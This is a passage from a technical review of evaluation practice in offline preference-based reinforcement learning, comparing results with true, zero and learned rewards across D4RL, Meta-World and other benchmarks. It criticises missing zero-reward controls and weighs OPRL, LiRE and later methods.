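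With 100 as the best return, ATAC's scores give an estimated bias of about 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay. For CQL on hopper-medium, where the worst score is 36.9, the estimate is only 1.6. In the theory, the bias is a property of the data, but the estimate also depends on the algorithm. The estimate also can't independently explain why an algorithm succeeds with wrong rewards, because it is calculated from that success. Li and colleagues suggest finding a way to measure the bias without training any policies.

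### How this compares with the original finding

The new results support what Shin and colleagues said about expert data, and the theory gives a reason for it. The results also show that some policies trained on wrong rewards perform much better than the behavior in the data. Li and colleagues mistakenly say that Shin and colleagues tested random rewards. They also say that the earlier paper did not explain the effect on non-expert data, although its argument about episode length applies there too.

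Li and colleagues conclude that offline algorithms need a good reward on HalfCheetah, whereas Shin and colleagues found that AWR loses little without one on most of the HalfCheetah datasets. They disagree partly because they apply different standards. On halfcheetah-medium, ATAC scores 51.2 with the true reward and 43.1 with zero reward, a loss of about 16%, which is under the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues used to select tasks. But 43.1 is barely better than behavior cloning, so almost all of ATAC's improvement over the recorded behavior depends on the reward. A dataset like this leaves a small but real margin for testing reward learning.

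### "Doubly robust" and "intrinsically safe"

Li and colleagues call offline learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. They also warn that the bias may conflict with what the user wants, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behavior. These statements are compatible only because the theorem assumes that the data include everything the optimal policy does. If the data leave out the desired behavior, pessimism will keep the agent away from it whatever the reward. The paper cites social bias in the data as a problem that new reward labels may not fix.

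Their claim that offline learning is "intrinsically safe" similarly requires that the data contain only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within them. They tested it on 16 SafetyGymnasium datasets, in which simulated robots incur costs for unsafe behavior. They deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. The results were comparable to those of specialized safety algorithms, but ATAC exceeded the cost limit on seven of the 16 tasks. On the four circling tasks, its cost was 2.8 to 6 times the limit. Unsafe behavior is unlikely under the theory's assumptions, but these experiments do not support relying on that in practice.

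### Evidence since 2023

Later work supports the view that the effect depends on both the data and the algorithm. Zhou and Biyik point out that rewards have little effect on algorithms trained on purely expert data, while purely random data often make it hard to learn any good policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) reports that labeling data with zero rewards affected IQL and CQL much more than BPPO, an algorithm that improves a cloned policy in small steps. The paper attributes this difference to IQL and CQL repeatedly updating value estimates from other estimates, so that errors can accumulate. This is a plausible reason for CQL's sensitivity, but the comparison covers only one driving task and uses rewards during training. Some researchers now avoid the problem by choosing other benchmarks, as *From Reward-Free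 Representations to Preferences* (2026) does.

*TROFI* (2025) argues, by contrast, that a well-designed reward is especially important offline because the agent cannot collect new data to correct its value estimates. In one experiment on halfcheetah-medium, rescaling the true reward improved the policy, although this should not change which policy is best. The new scale probably made the values easier to learn. A learned reward could therefore beat the true reward on this dataset without containing more information about the task.

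## Tasks and controls that do test a learned reward

Shin and colleagues report OPRL's results on a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. On this scale, the better of the two constant rewards gets about 97 on halfcheetah-medium, where the degradation is only 2.5%. It gets 80 on halfcheetah-random and 13 on maze2d-umaze. A learned reward that scores 90 is therefore worse than a constant on halfcheetah-medium. On halfcheetah-random it recovers half of what the true reward adds over the constant (10 of 20 points), and on maze2d-umaze it recovers almost nine tenths (77 of 87).

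### Five ways to choose queries

The paper compares five ways of choosing preference queries. The simplest picks pairs of segments at random. The other four first estimate how uncertain the reward model is. Two use the ensemble of networks described earlier, and two use dropout, which involves training one network and running it 30 times, each time with a random part of its last layer switched off.

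Both kinds of estimate work with either of two selection rules, the disagreement measure, p(1 − p), or information gain, which also takes into account how confident each prediction is. Information gain is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If half of the networks give the first segment a 51% chance of being preferred and the other half give it 49%, disagreement is at its maximum, but information gain is almost zero because every network is close to 50%. If the two halves instead give it 90% and 10%, disagreement is the same, but information gain is 0.53 bits.

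The table compares the constant rewards with OPRL's results with AWR. The kitchen baseline comes from the degradation the paper reports, because the printed scores are not precise enough.

| Dataset | Better constant reward | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement | Range of all five methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 97 | 102.2 | 103.0 | 94–103 |
| hopper-medium | 104 | 90.4 | 93.6 | 89–94 |
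| halfcheetah-random | 80 | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84–114 |
| kitchen-complete | 75 | 79.6 | 105.0 | 49–159 |
| maze2d-umaze | 13 | 78.2 | 93.5 | 61–94 |
| maze2d-medium | −11 | 71.6 | 86.4 | 44–86 |
| flow-merge-random | −73 | 110.1 | 89.0 | 84–110 |

On halfcheetah-medium, all five methods score between 94 and 103, and so does a constant reward, so these scores can't be used to tell a good reward model from one that has learned nothing. On maze2d-medium, the methods range from 44 to 86, all far above the constant reward.

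On Hopper, 24 of the 25 OPRL results across five datasets are below the score obtained with the average reward, which is uninformative. One possible reason is that comparisons between segments of equal length cannot determine whether rewards should be positive or negative. A reward model may therefore rank segments well but lose the incentive to avoid falling that a positive constant reward provides when a fall ends the episode.

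### OPRL on the five selected tasks

Ensemble disagreement gave the best policy on three of the five tasks that passed the 20% threshold: both mazes and halfcheetah-random. The mazes needed only 10 to 15 answers. Shin and colleagues conclude that ensemble disagreement beats random queries on all five tasks, but in their table random queries score 110.1 on flow-merge-random, the best result of any method, while ensemble disagreement scores 89.0.

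The advantage in the larger maze is also fragile. An appendix to the paper reports interquartile means, which give less weight to the best and worst of the three runs. By this measure, random queries score 90.6 and ensemble disagreement scores 91.4, so the gap shrinks from 15 points to 0.8. A single bad run probably produced most of the original gap. With CQL instead of AWR, ensemble disagreement does worse than random queries in both mazes (54.8 against 87.0, and 33.1 against 41.1).

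The scale magnifies the apparent win on halfcheetah-random. The entire range from 84 to 114 corresponds to about 87 points of raw return, and AWR learns little from this data even with the true reward.

The mazes and flow-merge-random show that OPRL learns something useful from a few comparisons, but they are much weaker evidence about which query method is best.

### Tasks that the recordings do not demonstrate

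Shin and colleagues also designed new tasks in which the desired behavior is different from anything the recordings were meant to show.

The first task is a variant of maze2d-medium with a forbidden region in the middle. After 25 queries chosen by ensemble disagreement, the policy took a longer route to the goal and avoided the region.

The second group uses a maze without inner walls, where the recordings show a ball moving between random points. OPRL learned from these recordings to circle the maze in either direction, trace a "2" or a "Z", or stay near the top. One of the researchers answered the queries for the counter-clockwise orbit. No recorded segment contains a full orbit, so the policy had to join parts of different recorded paths.

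The third group is based on CartPole, in which a cart moves along a track to control a hinged pole. Episodes normally end when the pole tips too far, but here they always last 200 steps, so the pole can swing all the way round. The dataset contains 1,000 runs with random actions. The table gives the average number of steps on which the cart was in view and the pole was doing what the task required.

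| Behavior | Random recordings | OPRL policy |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing | 23.1 | 111.4 |
| Spinning clockwise | 71.4 | 128.2 |
| Spinning counter-clockwise | 72.1 | 190.4 |

The paper reports no zero-reward control for any of the new tasks, but the design of the two spinning tasks largely makes up for this. The pole cannot turn both ways at once, so any one policy's clockwise and counter-clockwise counts over 200 steps add up to at most 200. OPRL's two policies reach 128 and 190, which together exceed that limit. With zero rewards, the two tasks would have identical training data, and the algorithm would learn the same policy for both, apart from random variation. That policy could not match both scores, so the preferences must have made a difference.

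Balancing has no opposite task to compare it with. Since every run has the same length, AWR with any constant reward should copy the random behavior and balance for about 23 steps. This is a prediction, not a measurement, and it assumes that the policy samples its actions. If it always took the most likely action, it could behave quite differently from the recordings even after copying the random behavior.

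The forbidden-region task needs a different kind of control. A zero-reward policy would probably fail to reach the goal at all, as it did in the ordinary version of this maze. A policy trained only to reach the goal would be a more useful comparison, because it would show how often the ball enters the region when no preference penalizes it. For this task and the open maze, the paper gives example trajectories but no scores. The trajectories demonstrate what preference learning can do, but they cannot be used to rank methods.

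### Six people instead of a program

In a pilot study, six participants taught the agent the goal in maze2d-medium. Each answered 100 randomly chosen queries, because the ensemble could not retrain fast enough between questions. OPRL then selected 15 of the stored answers, either at random or by one of its four active methods.

With all 600 answers pooled, selecting queries by ensemble disagreement scored 122.6 and selecting them at random scored 122.5. The true reward scored 134.6, and the two constant rewards scored 30.5 and 34.5, so people's answers supplied nearly all the information the policy needed. The study provides no evidence that active selection helps. When each participant's answers were used separately, random selection did slightly better on average (119.8 against 117.3). Shin and colleagues suggest that choosing queries carefully matters more when there are more to choose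 from. This is plausible, but a study with six people and a pool of 600 can't establish it.

All six participants also taught the agent to orbit the open maze.

### Building data on which wrong rewards fail

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* replaces D4RL with new datasets from Meta-World and the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies and movement tasks. For the main datasets, the researchers trained agents on the true reward and kept all the data collected until the agents succeeded in about half of their attempts. These datasets therefore contain a mix of failures, partial successes and successes.

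The paper's method, LiRE, places each new segment in a ranked list by comparing it with segments already there. The lists yield about 11 training pairs for each comparison. LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear function.

An appendix reports IQL results from checking the data with wrong rewards (zero, random and negated), but the main comparison of methods leaves them out. The table combines both sets of results, showing success rates in percent with 500 preference labels.

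| Task | True reward | Zero reward | OPRL | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 67.2 |
| box-close | 93.4 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 51.5 |
| sweep-into | 78.8 | 24.7 | 25.9 | 49.1 |
| sweep | 98.3 | 0.2 | 94.1 | 77.5 |
| drawer-open | 100.0 | 25.7 | 94.1 | 99.4 |

On button-press-topdown, OPRL scores 12.1%, which is no improvement over the zero-reward result. LiRE recovers 72% of the difference between zero reward and true reward. On sweep-into, OPRL succeeds in a quarter of its attempts, the same rate as with zero reward.

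A learned reward can improve performance substantially on these datasets, but not on most of D4RL. The simulator doesn't explain the difference, because Li and colleagues also used Meta-World. Some of their policies succeeded with wrong rewards when trained on recordings that ended as soon as an attempt succeeded. Anyone who collects new data therefore has to check again whether policies can succeed with wrong rewards.

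A dataset like this can show that a learned reward is bad, but not why. In the same paper, switching OPRL to the linear function raised its success rate on button-press-topdown from 12.1% to 30.0%, while LiRE with the usual exponential function reached only 12.9%. Much of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from the function, not from how they collect preferences.

### Evaluation practice in 2026

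Researchers still use these controls unevenly. Zhou and Biyik plot their true-reward and zero-reward reference scores as horizontal lines in an appendix but do not print the numbers. Readers can see roughly where each learned reward falls between the two, but cannot calculate how much of the gap it closes. In the main text, Zhou and Biyik compare the learned rewards only with the true reward. They find that policies trained on the learned rewards do as well or slightly worse, and conclude that the reward models are suitable for training policies, but this conclusion also requires a comparison with the zero-reward score.

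*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* mostly uses the DeepMind Control Suite instead of D4RL, explicitly to avoid the survival instinct. The recordings come from ExORL, where agents explored by seeking unfamiliar states, without any task. The same recordings serve several tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run or walk, forwards or backwards.

The main comparisons include no zero-reward policy, but the opposite tasks provide some of the same evidence. The paper's new method scores 920 out of 1,000 for walking forwards and 983 for walking backwards. No single policy could score this high on both, so the preferences clearly mattered. OPRL scores 445 on each. A policy that ignored the preferences, walking forwards in half of its episodes and backwards in the rest, could in principle score up to 500 on each, so these results do not prove that OPRL learned anything. On the two-legged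 walking task, five earlier methods all score between 199 and 220. They may have learned equally little, or the data may limit them all in the same way. A zero-reward run would help distinguish between these explanations.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still uses D4RL. Its method combines several reward models to handle disagreement between annotators, and trains policies with IQL. It is tested on medium-replay and medium-expert data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, as well as on maze and Meta-World tasks. The experimental setup lists three other reward-learning methods as baselines but no uninformative reward. This omission matters most on the locomotion data. Li and colleagues found that IQL scores 36.1 on halfcheetah-medium-replay with zero rewards, so a method's score on that dataset means little unless it is compared with 36.1.

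### Choosing between the remedies

Selecting suitable tasks from an existing benchmark takes the least work, because the recordings and earlier results already exist. But the selection is valid only for the algorithm used to make it, and researchers now mostly use IQL, which Shin and colleagues did not test. New datasets can offer a wider margin and more varied behavior, but they have the same limitation. For instance, the wrong-reward check for the LiRE data covers only IQL.

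Adding a zero-reward score to each experiment avoids this limitation because the control uses the same algorithm as the learned reward. This requires one more set of training runs per dataset, or two where episodes vary in length and a positive constant reward is needed as well. But when the margin is only a few points, the test remains poor even with a control.

Researchers can also test the reward model directly, without using a policy, by measuring how often it predicts the preferred segment in pairs it has not seen. Chance accuracy is about 50% on any dataset. Shin and colleagues report this accuracy in an appendix. Here are their results for maze2d-medium after ten rounds of queries, next to the policy scores after the same number of rounds.

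| Query method | Accuracy on new pairs | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 68.6% | 71.6 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 78.3% | 86.4 |
| Ensemble information gain | 82.4% | 71.0 |
| Dropout disagreement | 79.5% | 52.6 |
| Dropout information gain | 75.6% | 44.4 |

All four active methods predict preferences better than random queries do, but only one of them leads to a clearly better policy. The most accurate reward model produces no better a policy than the least accurate one. On flow-merge-random, random queries give the lowest accuracy (84.1%) but the best policy.

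With three runs per score, some of this is noise. But accuracy also leaves out things that matter to a policy. It weights a near tie and an obvious difference equally, is unaffected by a constant added to the reward at every step, and is measured only on segments like those in the recordings. On Hopper, the reward models predicted 92% to 97% of new preferences correctly, yet policies trained on the learned rewards did worse than those trained on a constant reward in nearly every case. High accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned the preferences, but showing that this helps the agent still requires a comparison with an uninformative reward.
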